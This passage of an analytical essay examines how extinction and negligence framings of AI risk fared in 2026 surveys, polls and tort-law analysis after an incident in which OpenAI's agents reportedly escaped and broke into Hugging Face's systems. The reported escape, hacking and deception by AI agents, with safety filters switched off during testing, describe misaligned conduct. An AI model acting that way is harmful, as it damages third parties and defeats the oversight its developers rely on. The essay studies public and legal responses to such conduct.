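| Capability of causing existential harm | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing present harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability of causing present harm | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability of causing present harm | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
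| Likelihood of present harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harm | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harm | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also rose, though only one rise is clearly more than chance. The seventh fell by 0.42 in May. That drop would have been evidence that the headlines distract people from present harms, but it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, and the larger June experiment found no similar drop.

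The June p-value implies that the true change in the perceived impact of present harms was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale. If extinction headlines distract American readers from present harms, the effect is very small.

I should be said that the impact ratings are hard to interpret.

 

Participants thought existential harms were less likely than present ones, but rated the impact of both about equally when asked to assume they had happened. Taken literally, this means an existential catastrophe would be about as bad as biased software. Perhaps many people rated its impact lower because they found it far-fetched, despite that instruction.

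The experiments also leave part of the 2023 charge untested. Participants can rate every danger highly, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so talk of extinction could crowd out other subjects there without changing any reader's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about AI policies and signing a petition, but the main text of their article reports only the ratings.

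The LessWrong essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concluded that the claim that discussing long-term AI risks distracts from present ones "simply is not true". It added that any bias Hoes had probably ran against this finding, because she had announced the results with the dismissive phrase "sci-fi doom". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

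### Jobs and children first, extinction last

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would move people to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

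They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question shows a few messages, and the respondent picks the most and the least compelling. Here each person answered 15 questions with four messages each, which makes 60 showings. Divided among 18 messages, that is about 3.3 showings of each message per person, or roughly 3,540 across the whole sample. A simple way to score a message is:

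Score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

Suppose respondents chose a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 700 times. Its score would be (1,200 − 700) ÷ 3,540, or about 0.14. Scores can range from −1, if everyone always chose the message as worst, to 1, if everyone always chose it as best.

Messages about jobs came first, and those about children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and respondents more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling. Existential risk had the lowest average. It ranked worst or second worst in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract describes it as the lowest theme "across all demographics".

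MaxDiff is good at distinguishing between messages that people would all rate highly on an ordinary scale. It doesn't measure whether any of them is persuasive, because respondents pick one best and one worst message in every question, so the scores average about zero however persuasive the messages are. A respondent who finds all 18 messages convincing, but the extinction ones slightly less so, would keep choosing an extinction message as the worst, just like someone who thinks the idea of extinction from AI is nonsense. The results also don't show whether anyone changed their mind, since nobody answered questions about AI before and after reading the messages.

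The survey also tested only three messages per theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, pulled that theme's average below zero. Different messages about extinction might have done better or worse. None of the six themes was about companies' carelessness, and the survey took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want to build public pressure for AI regulation, which is a reason for some caution. But they had no obvious reason to want extinction warnings to fail, since they take extinction seriously themselves and write that early warnings of it moved them to act.

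Trippenbach and colleagues used Google searches to measure salience. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 extinction statement and rose in late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The researchers see this as a sign that a concrete harm can get people interested in regulation. But Raine's death also led to a lawsuit, so the coverage gave readers a possible culprit as well as a victim. Search figures can't show whether the harm or the possible culprit mattered, and the researchers acknowledge that the figures are a rough guide to lasting concern.

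### Why people discount extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so they don't see how quickly AI could become dangerous. And they engage more with information they can relate to their own lives. The researchers describe their use of these theories as "inferential", because they did not test them on messages about AI.

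The first reason fits the paper's results poorly. If reminders of death put people off, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have failed too, but they ranked in the middle. Focus group participants also repeatedly brought up Raine and Sewell Setzer, another teenager whose suicide the press linked to a chatbot, which they probably would not have done if they were avoiding the subject of death.

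The message about exponential growth has a similar problem. The message about jobs ranked first, even though fears about jobs also depend largely on what AI will do later, since American unemployment was only 4.2 percent when the researchers wrote.

Personal relevance is a better explanation, because most people have a job or know a child. It less easily explains why people aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, since many of them have retired, though they may have been thinking of their families. The researchers also had to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved public opinion even though its audience had never lived through one. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If that is right, extinction messages should become more effective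 once people have seen a real incident that resembles the danger.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined objections to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59 percent of Americans had agreed with the statement. The organisation then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and sorted the comments of the 31.2 percent who disagreed.

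| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

Many who disagreed with the statement objected to its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Rethink Priorities points out that such people might still support action on AI, so the statement's wording may have reduced agreement with it. Others thought the danger was distant, including one person who couldn't get Siri to transcribe a text message.

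Fear of death could still explain these comments, because people may invent reasons to dismiss a thought that frightens them. But people who say that AI isn't dangerous yet, or that its makers can always switch it off, are making factual claims, and events can make those claims harder to believe.

### Longer arguments

A survey experiment in May 2024 tested messages with more room for an argument than a headline or a single sentence. About 3,000 Americans read either a definition of AI alone or the definition followed by a mock news article of about 400 words. One article described AI's risks, such as surveillance and students who never learn to write, and the other described its benefits.

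The article on risks made people's expectations of AI more negative by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the article on benefits made them more positive by half as much. The risk article also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation, but only by 0.21 points, about a quarter of its effect on expectations. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so this filter may have left the reading groups more attentive than the control group. The risk article also combined different risks, so it is impossible to tell which of them changed people's minds.

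*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after an event on the extinction argument, held at Harvard on 11 March 2026. The event lasted about an hour. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and questions from the audience.

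Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of participants did not change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this exaggerates the change because participants chose from a few broad ranges and the median only had to move from one range to the next.

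People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 in that group gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Before the event, people who knew the arguments well had given much the same estimates as people who did not, so the talk itself seems to have caused the difference.

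The audience was far from typical, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Its median estimate before the talk was 50 percent, while AI researchers had given 5 percent in response to a similar question in 2023, though that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because the talk did not persuade them.

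The event also shows how easily one can confuse worry with salience. The share of people who strongly agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent, but they did not have to rank it against other issues, which made it easy to agree.

### Messages that accuse companies

British researchers came closer to testing messages that blame companies. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* reports a December 2025 survey, with an effective sample of 2,774 adults, in which people listened to five recorded messages about AI policy. As they listened, they turned a dial from 0 to 100 to show how persuasive they found each moment, and they gave a considered rating at the end.

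| Message | What it calls for | Considered rating |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Consent and payment before AI companies use people's work | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | Legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 72.7 |
| Workers | A say for workers and unions | 72.2 |
| Runaway AI | Human control over AI, with safeguards built now | 70.4 |
| Innovation | Flexible rules that favour innovation | 67.1 |

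The copyright message accused AI companies of taking people's work. When listeners heard "that's not progress; it's robbery", the average dial reading climbed 11.6 points in eight seconds, the steepest rise in any of the messages. The message about runaway AI had the lowest final dial reading. In a focus group, one woman compared it to the year 2000 computer scare, and another said you could just "pull the plug out".

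Diffusion.Au concludes that the best predictor of a message's success is whether it names specific actors, a concrete harm and a clear remedy. Five messages are too few to support this conclusion, because they also differ in subject and proposed policy. The copyright and runaway AI messages were only five points apart in the considered ratings. An accusation of robbery alleges deliberate wrongdoing, so its success is weak evidence of how people would respond to an accusation of carelessness.

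Low dial readings can also be interpreted in more than one way. When the workers message described corporations replacing British staff, some groups' readings fell below the neutral point of 50. Diffusion.Au took this to mean that listeners disliked the prospect, not the message. When the average reading for runaway AI dipped to 49.7 just after the recording ended, the report called it a brief move towards disagreement, but listeners might equally have disliked the prospect of runaway AI.

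Diffusion.Au also advises campaigners never to suggest that "AI" is the actor, because people build and deploy these systems and should answer for them. OpenAI's critics gave much the same advice about the word "rogue". But the survey did not test this advice, because none of its five messages came in two versions that differed only in who was acting.

After the Hugging Face incident, Engagious tested messages in separate focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The first round, on 28 and 29 July 2026, supported the case for catastrophic risk with warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's models had escaped and hacked others. It reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect"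 and that many participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident, were horrified.

This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' account of *The Day After*, in which a real event makes a remote danger easier to imagine. They had also worried that films such as *The Terminator* make AI takeover seem unreal. Participants in the second round mentioned several such films, though after the script had raised science fiction, and the films did not reassure them.

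The evidence is still thin. The Engagious summary gives no scores or sample sizes, and the company changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The results also can't show which framing persuaded people, because the recommended script uses both. It describes a model that escapes and deceives, which fits the catastrophe framing, then calls for rules because the leading companies do not take safety seriously, which fits the negligence framing.

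Participants needed less persuading to support the policies than to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They already supported the six measures, including compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", in the first round, when many of them still found catastrophe implausible. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and one liberal woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

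### The missing comparison

None of these tests directly compares extinction language with negligence language, and no known published test does. The gap is less surprising given how little suitable research exists. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI and found that only 12.4 percent used survey experiments. It found almost no studies of AI that matches human abilities in every area.

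| Test | Outcome measured | Treatment of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Worry | No separate theme |
| Mock news articles, May 2024 | Worry and support for regulation | No separate theme |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Stated willingness to act, as a ranking | No separate theme |
| Kestin and Soares | Worry and agreement that AI is a priority | Question assumes they proceed largely unimpeded |
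| Diffusion.Au | Persuasiveness of policy messages | Accused of taking work and replacing staff |
| Engagious | Reactions to messages and support for policies | Blamed for neglecting safety, alongside a story of escaping AI |

None of the tests measured salience before and after a message, although salience is what campaigners say they most need to change.

Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, the web version of the British report, comes closest to a direct comparison. It tested two arguments for regulation, one about wealth and one about an AI takeover, against an argument for innovation. Both won easily, and the takeover argument did slightly better than the wealth argument among the most populist groups. This conflicts somewhat with the dial test, in which the message about runaway AI trailed. In a separate question, 63.5 percent of people said they would rather "rein in the unchecked power of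 billionaires" than support business to drive growth, including 55 percent of those who planned to vote for the right-wing party Reform UK.

These answers suggest that both fear of AI and resentment of its owners can win support for regulation. But hostility to wealth is a poor substitute for a judgment that a company failed to take precautions, because the wealth of a company's owners doesn't show how careful the company was.

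## What polls found before and after the 2026 incidents

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked a national sample of Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. The university's press release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put the combined 73 percent in its headline and opened with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents".

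Americans had been turning against AI for at least a year before OpenAI's admission of 21 July, and pollsters asked very few questions in the same words before and after it. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the 73 percent is a response to the attack on Hugging Face.

### Fear of AI and distrust of its makers

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of people had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Eighty-six percent supported making the companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

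Most of the people who feared for human survival must also have distrusted the companies' leaders. If 73 percent of a sample gives one answer and 74 percent gives another, at least 47 percent (73 + 74 − 100) must have given both. The overlap would be that small only if everyone who was not concerned about survival distrusted the leaders, so it was probably larger. About half the country or more therefore felt both alarm about machines and suspicion of companies, although critics of the catastrophe framing worry that the first will displace the second. General distrust of AI executives is, however, less specific than a judgment that OpenAI was careless in July.

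When Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Neither answer describes negligence, so the question doesn't measure support for one framing over the other. The first answer suggests deliberate harm, such as by a terrorist or a fraudster. A company whose agents attack strangers while nobody is watching doesn't clearly fit either answer. No national poll in 2026 seems to have asked who should be held responsible for an agent incident, so the experiments on blame remain the best evidence on that question.

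People can distrust AI executives and still believe their warnings. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports on a mid-September poll that the London firm Public First conducted for Politico. About half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say. Only 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing, a view common among the critics whom reporters quoted in July.

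Distrust of the companies was also widespread before the incidents. In May, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Seventy-eight percent said the companies wanted more power for themselves, and the same share said they wanted to replace human workers. But 71 percent also said the companies wanted scientific and medical advances, which means many respondents saw both good and bad motives.

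Most people wanted AI development to slow down or stop. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it, although most worried that models would act on their own to harm people. When Public First offered a starker choice, 48 percent said AI was "good enough" and favoured a pause, while 31 percent wanted development to continue.

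### When people gave their answers

On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's admission, Semafor reported that nearly four in ten Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Gallup and Bentley University had conducted the poll in early May, so the rise was not a response to the admission. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also reports that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had slipped from 31 to 27 percent.

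The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, finished a survey in June and published results from it in August and September. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported that 55 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first majority in that age group. A reader in August might well have connected this with the summer's break-ins.

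Other surveys ended just before the admission or continued through it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a survey that closed on 19 July, two days before the admission. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports answers collected from 5 July to 1 August. The university's announcement labels the results "August 2026", although only the last day of that period was in August.

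The table lists the main national polls of 2026 by field dates, the days people answered. A June voter survey comes from Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, summarises a September poll from the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The October figures come from Roser (2026), *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Quotation marks show a pollster's exact words.

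| Field dates, 2026 | Relative to 21 July | Poll and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–23 March | Before | Quinnipiac University, 1,397 adults | In "your day-to-day life", will AI do more good or more harm? | 55% more harm, 34% more good |
| 4–11 May | Before | Gallup, 3,270 adults | Does AI do more harm, more good, or equal amounts? | 39% more harm, 52% equal, 9% more good |
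| 13–15 May | Before | CBS News, 2,064 adults | Do AI companies encourage AI's use to "give themselves more power"? | 78% yes |
| 29 May–3 June | Before | Jain, 3,008 registered voters | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| 22–28 June | Before | Pew Research Center, 3,488 adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you "more concerned than excited"? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited |
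| 16 June–19 July | Before | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,320 adults | Will AI's impact on the US over the next ten years be positive or negative? | 39% negative, 18% positive |
| 5 July–1 August | Before and after | Rutgers University, 5,154 adults | How do you feel about AI? | 50% worried, 30% angry |
| 13–15 September | After | Politico poll in The Express Tribune, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
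| 24–28 September | After | AP-NORC poll in Labow, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| September, published on the 30th | After | Quinnipiac University, adults nationwide | How concerned are you that AI "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 73% concerned |
| September, published on the 30th | After | Quinnipiac University, adults nationwide | In your day-to-day life, will AI do more good or more harm? | 53% more harm, 34% more good |
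| 9–13 October | After | Ipsos poll in Roser, 2,545 adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

The samples differ in quality. Roser counts only polls that choose people at random, which excludes online panels that anyone can join. In one such panel he cites, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3 percent when Pew asked a random sample the same question. Rutgers did not use a random sample, and the polling company YouGov, which ran the May survey for CBS, relies on people who sign up. Such polls are more reliable for tracking one question over time than for estimating a single percentage, because a panel's bias may stay much the same from year to year.

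### Questions asked in the same words

The results in the table mostly come from different questions, so the differences between them cannot measure a change in opinion. Our World in Data has noted that pollsters rarely repeat a question about AI over many years.

The clearest exception is Quinnipiac University's question about whether AI will do more harm or good in respondents' daily lives. When Quinnipiac first asked it in April 2025, 44 percent expected more harm than good. The figure was 55 percent in March 2026 and 53 percent in September. It rose 11 points in the year before the incidents, and the 2-point drop afterward was smaller than the March poll's 3.3-point margin of error.

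This is weaker evidence than it looks that the incidents left opinion unchanged, because the question is about people's own daily lives, which the attack on Hugging Face barely affected. Someone could become much more afraid of losing control of AI and still expect it to keep helping with emails. The survival question would be a better test, but Quinnipiac's March results contain no earlier answer to compare with the 73 percent.

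YouGov has a longer series of polls asking how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned, though at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. The total fell to 43 percent that November, according to YouGov (2023), and to 36 percent in a survey at the end of 2024 that MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* described. YouGov (2025) then reported that concern had risen since March of that year. Concern about extinction can evidently fall by ten points and start to recover without an agent incident on the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

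YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, shows that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Without a reading from just before July, nobody can tell how much of the liberals' 19-point rise came after the admission. Conservatives' concern may also have changed in between. Concern among the public as a whole had fallen by 2024, and if it fell among conservatives too, it must have risen again since.

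In Pew Research Center's polls, the main change came even earlier. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. It was 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in 2026. Pew has not published results on this question from after the admission.

Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in February and March and again in June and July, so differences between the samples explain little of the change. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, which could be chance. Opposition to new data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, rose from 49 to 61 percent. That rise came before anyone outside OpenAI and its closest contacts knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

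Rutgers found that the share of Americans who felt angry about AI had risen from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent. People usually direct anger at someone, whereas they can worry about a machine, but the researchers did not ask whom people were angry with. Also, only the last 12 of the survey's 28 days fell on or after the date of the admission.

### How a question can raise fear

Quinnipiac's survival question is easy to answer with some concern, because it asks about future AI systems that "could potentially" pose a threat. A person who thinks the chance is one in a hundred might still be somewhat concerned. YouGov's question is more demanding, because it refers to the end of the human race and includes the words "if at all", which make it easier to report no concern. Much of the gap between YouGov's 36 percent in 2024 and Quinnipiac's 73 percent less than two years later may come from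 this difference in wording, so the two figures don't show that fear doubled.

Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. In March Quinnipiac gave people two choices, more harm or more good, and 55 percent chose harm. Two months later Gallup added a third choice, equal amounts of both, which 52 percent chose, while 39 percent chose harm and 9 percent chose good. Public opinion had probably not changed much in between, but only Quinnipiac could report a majority expecting more harm.

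Politico's question offered several levels of risk, and 63 percent of respondents (17 + 20 + 26) chose moderate or higher. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described that total as fear. The share who chose a level above moderate was 37 percent. In Jain's survey, 27 percent of voters called extinction from AI likely. These figures are compatible, since many people think a disaster is possible without expecting it.

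### What else happened that summer

Suppose a pollster had asked a perfect question on 20 July and repeated it on 20 September. The difference between the two results would still have several possible sources:

Later result − earlier result = effect of the incidents + effect of other events + change already under way + chance and differences between the samples

A before-and-after poll measures only the total change in opinion. To isolate the incidents' effect, one has to estimate what people would have answered in September if the incidents had never happened. The harm figure in Quinnipiac's polls rose by about one point a month between April 2025 and March 2026, when it reached 55 percent. If it would otherwise have stayed there, the estimated effect by September is −2 points. If it would have kept rising at the same rate, to about 61 percent, the estimate is −8. Taken literally, either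 estimate would mean that agents breaking into computers had reassured people, which is an absurd conclusion.

Besides the incidents, Americans had heard by mid-September about a public resignation and a call from the heads of leading AI companies for slower development. Public First began its interviews for Politico the day after NPR reported that call. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives these events as background to the AP-NORC poll, along with President Trump's opposition to a slowdown and the arguments over data centres in the midterm campaigns. Warnings alone may raise concern. After the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, YouGov (2023) reported a ten-point rise in the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival.

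The incidents and the warnings are also hard to separate in principle, because the incidents may have helped cause the warnings. If the attack on Hugging Face persuaded a company head to speak out and the speech frightened the public, the attack had an indirect effect. Many people may have heard about the attack only through such warnings, since most participants in Engagious' August focus groups had not heard of it.

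Pollsters could use better designs. Rutgers could compare the people it questioned before 21 July with those it questioned afterwards, provided the two groups were otherwise alike. Annenberg could interview its panel again and ask what each person had heard, though people who follow AI news differ from those who don't. Only a survey experiment avoids that problem, because it assigns people to groups at random.

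### Democrats and Republicans change places

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The parties were about level in June 2025, at 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans. By June 2026, the figures were 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans.

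Confidence in AI shows the same reversal. In Rutgers polling, the share of Democrats who trusted AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 percent. The national figure stayed close to 46 percent, so it didn't show the change.

The Washington Times (2026) linked a similar split over AI companies to the change of administration, since Trump's government has promoted AI and reduced federal oversight. That explanation fits the timing better than the incidents do, because the partisan gap was about as wide before the admission as after it. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned about AI. Six months later, YouGov asked a different question, and 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks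 very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

Democrats and Republicans differ mostly in how strongly they feel. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned. In Politico's September poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, although Trump had played down such fears.

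The parties are even closer on remedies. Rutgers found that 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. They disagreed more about pace, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast.

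### AI in the midterm elections

Few voters ranked AI among their main concerns before the incidents. In Jain's survey, only 6 percent put it among their top two issues. While 27 percent thought human extinction from AI was likely, nearly all of them, a quarter of all voters, left AI out of their top two. The title's claim that these people "don't care" is too strong, since someone can care about an issue outside their top two. But as far as the rounded figures show, people who thought extinction likely were hardly more inclined than other voters to make AI a priority.

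The AP-NORC poll cannot show whether this had changed by late September, because people rated the goals separately instead of ranking them. About as many people gave a high rating to protecting workers as to keeping AI under human control.

Data centres were the most visible AI issue in the November elections. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from exit polls that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their communities. This opposition has little to do with rogue agents. When Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons in March, 72 percent cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. The exit polls measured what voters thought about data centres, not whether the issue decided their votes.

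Voters who did put AI first would have had trouble choosing a party on that basis. In an April poll reported by Fox News (2026), 51 percent preferred the Democrats on AI and 46 percent the Republicans. In September, an AP-NORC poll let people reject both parties, and 39 percent did, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans.

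## What each description asks of courts and governments

Before the US elections in November 2026, state officials asked judges to penalise OpenAI and to stop it from building stronger models. The first demand fits the negligence framing, which leads to penalties, investigations and security standards for particular companies. People who accept the catastrophe framing may think a judgment against one company is not enough, because a rival could build the same dangerous system a few months later. They want to test the most advanced systems, or slow or stop their development, everywhere before anything terrible happens.

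### Suing over a break-in

Negligence belongs to tort law, the body of law under which people sue others for harm. A person suing for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a foreseeable kind. Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects tort law to largely govern the most advanced AI until governments regulate its development more firmly.

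Negligence fits agent incidents better than hacking law does because the claimant doesn't have to prove intent. The main American hacking statute covers people who "intentionally access" a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, that the law professor Paul Ohm raised this gap at a Senate hearing on "rogue AI".

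If Hugging Face sued for negligence over the July attack, it would first have to establish that the defendant owed it a duty of care. American courts readily find a duty to take care not to injure people or damage their property, but they are more reluctant when the only loss is money. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near Los Angeles recover income they had lost because of a huge gas leak. Hugging Face would therefore want to show that the agents damaged its computers or data, not only that the clean-up was expensive.

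Next comes breach. Judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. According to Judge Learned Hand, a person is careless if they omit a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. By OpenAI's own account, the filters in its public products would have detected the attack, so one useful precaution was already available. The company could answer that filters would have spoiled a test of the most its models could do. That is a fair reason to switch them off, but it also makes P larger, which justifies spending more on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI could add that its rivals had similar accidents. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, though Hand also held, in a 1932 case about tugboats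 without radios, that a whole industry can be careless.

To prove causation, Hugging Face would have to show that better precautions would have prevented the attack or reduced the harm, but not that OpenAI's lapse was the only cause. A California jury might reduce the award because of the credentials exposed on the internet, since it can assign part of the fault to the victim, as mock jurors did in the experiments on blame.

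The harm must also have been foreseeable. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, predicts that courts will find this difficult to decide in AI cases. A defendant usually has to foresee only the general kind of harm, not each step towards it. A court could therefore find the break-in foreseeable even if nobody expected the message board, especially since an OpenAI team had seen some unauthorised activity in May. Calling the agent "rogue" could help a company more in court than in a headline, because a defendant may escape liability if an independent and unforeseeable act led to the harm.

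Hugging Face would also have to prove the harm it suffered, which seems to have been limited. Ajeya Cotra was frightened that stronger agents might do something far worse, but that possibility would not increase any compensation the court awarded.

### When reasonable care is not enough

Precautions reduce the risk of an incident but don't eliminate it. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if agents can harm third parties even when everyone has taken reasonable care.

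In a hypothetical case, a test is worth $60,000 to a company. Without monitoring, its agents have a 2 percent chance of doing $10 million of damage to a stranger. Monitoring costs $30,000 and cuts the chance to 0.5 percent. Monitoring therefore prevents an expected loss of $150,000, and a company that goes without it is negligent. A company that pays for monitoring has done its duty and comes out $30,000 ahead, but strangers still bear an expected loss of $50,000 without compensation.

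Under strict liability, the company would pay for the damage however careful it had been. The test would cost the company $80,000 on average, more than the test is worth, so the company would have good reason to cancel it. Negligence law rarely has this effect, because courts mostly ask how carefully a company did something, not whether it should have done it at all.

American courts already apply strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Older cases called these activities "ultrahazardous", a word that Keith Porcaro applied to advanced AI in the title of his July essay. Strict liability draws on both framings. Like the catastrophe framing, it treats an activity as dangerous even when done carefully, and like the negligence framing, it makes a particular company pay. But it drops the negligence framing's central accusation, since a company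 can be liable without having done anything wrong.

*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes "across-the-board strict liability" for AI but grants that the idea is tempting, because it is hard to say how a self-driving car could be negligent or to prove that a neural network made of billions of numbers is defective. These difficulties are smaller in a case like the July attack, where a claimant could point to missing monitoring without mentioning the network. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, likewise attributes the common view that existing law cannot cope with AI to "technological exceptionalism".

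Strict liability could also discourage tests that the public needs. If the company in the example was testing its models for dangerous abilities, much of the benefit would go to other people, and the test might be worth far more than $60,000 to society as a whole.

Both rules fail for the worst disasters, because no company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed millions, and nobody would be left to sue after extinction. An article in Lawfare argues that the threat of judgments and costly settlements can push developers towards safer practices. That threat works best when the company could afford to pay for the harm and someone is left to claim, so people who fear extinction usually want controls that apply beforehand.

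### Ferguson and the tool

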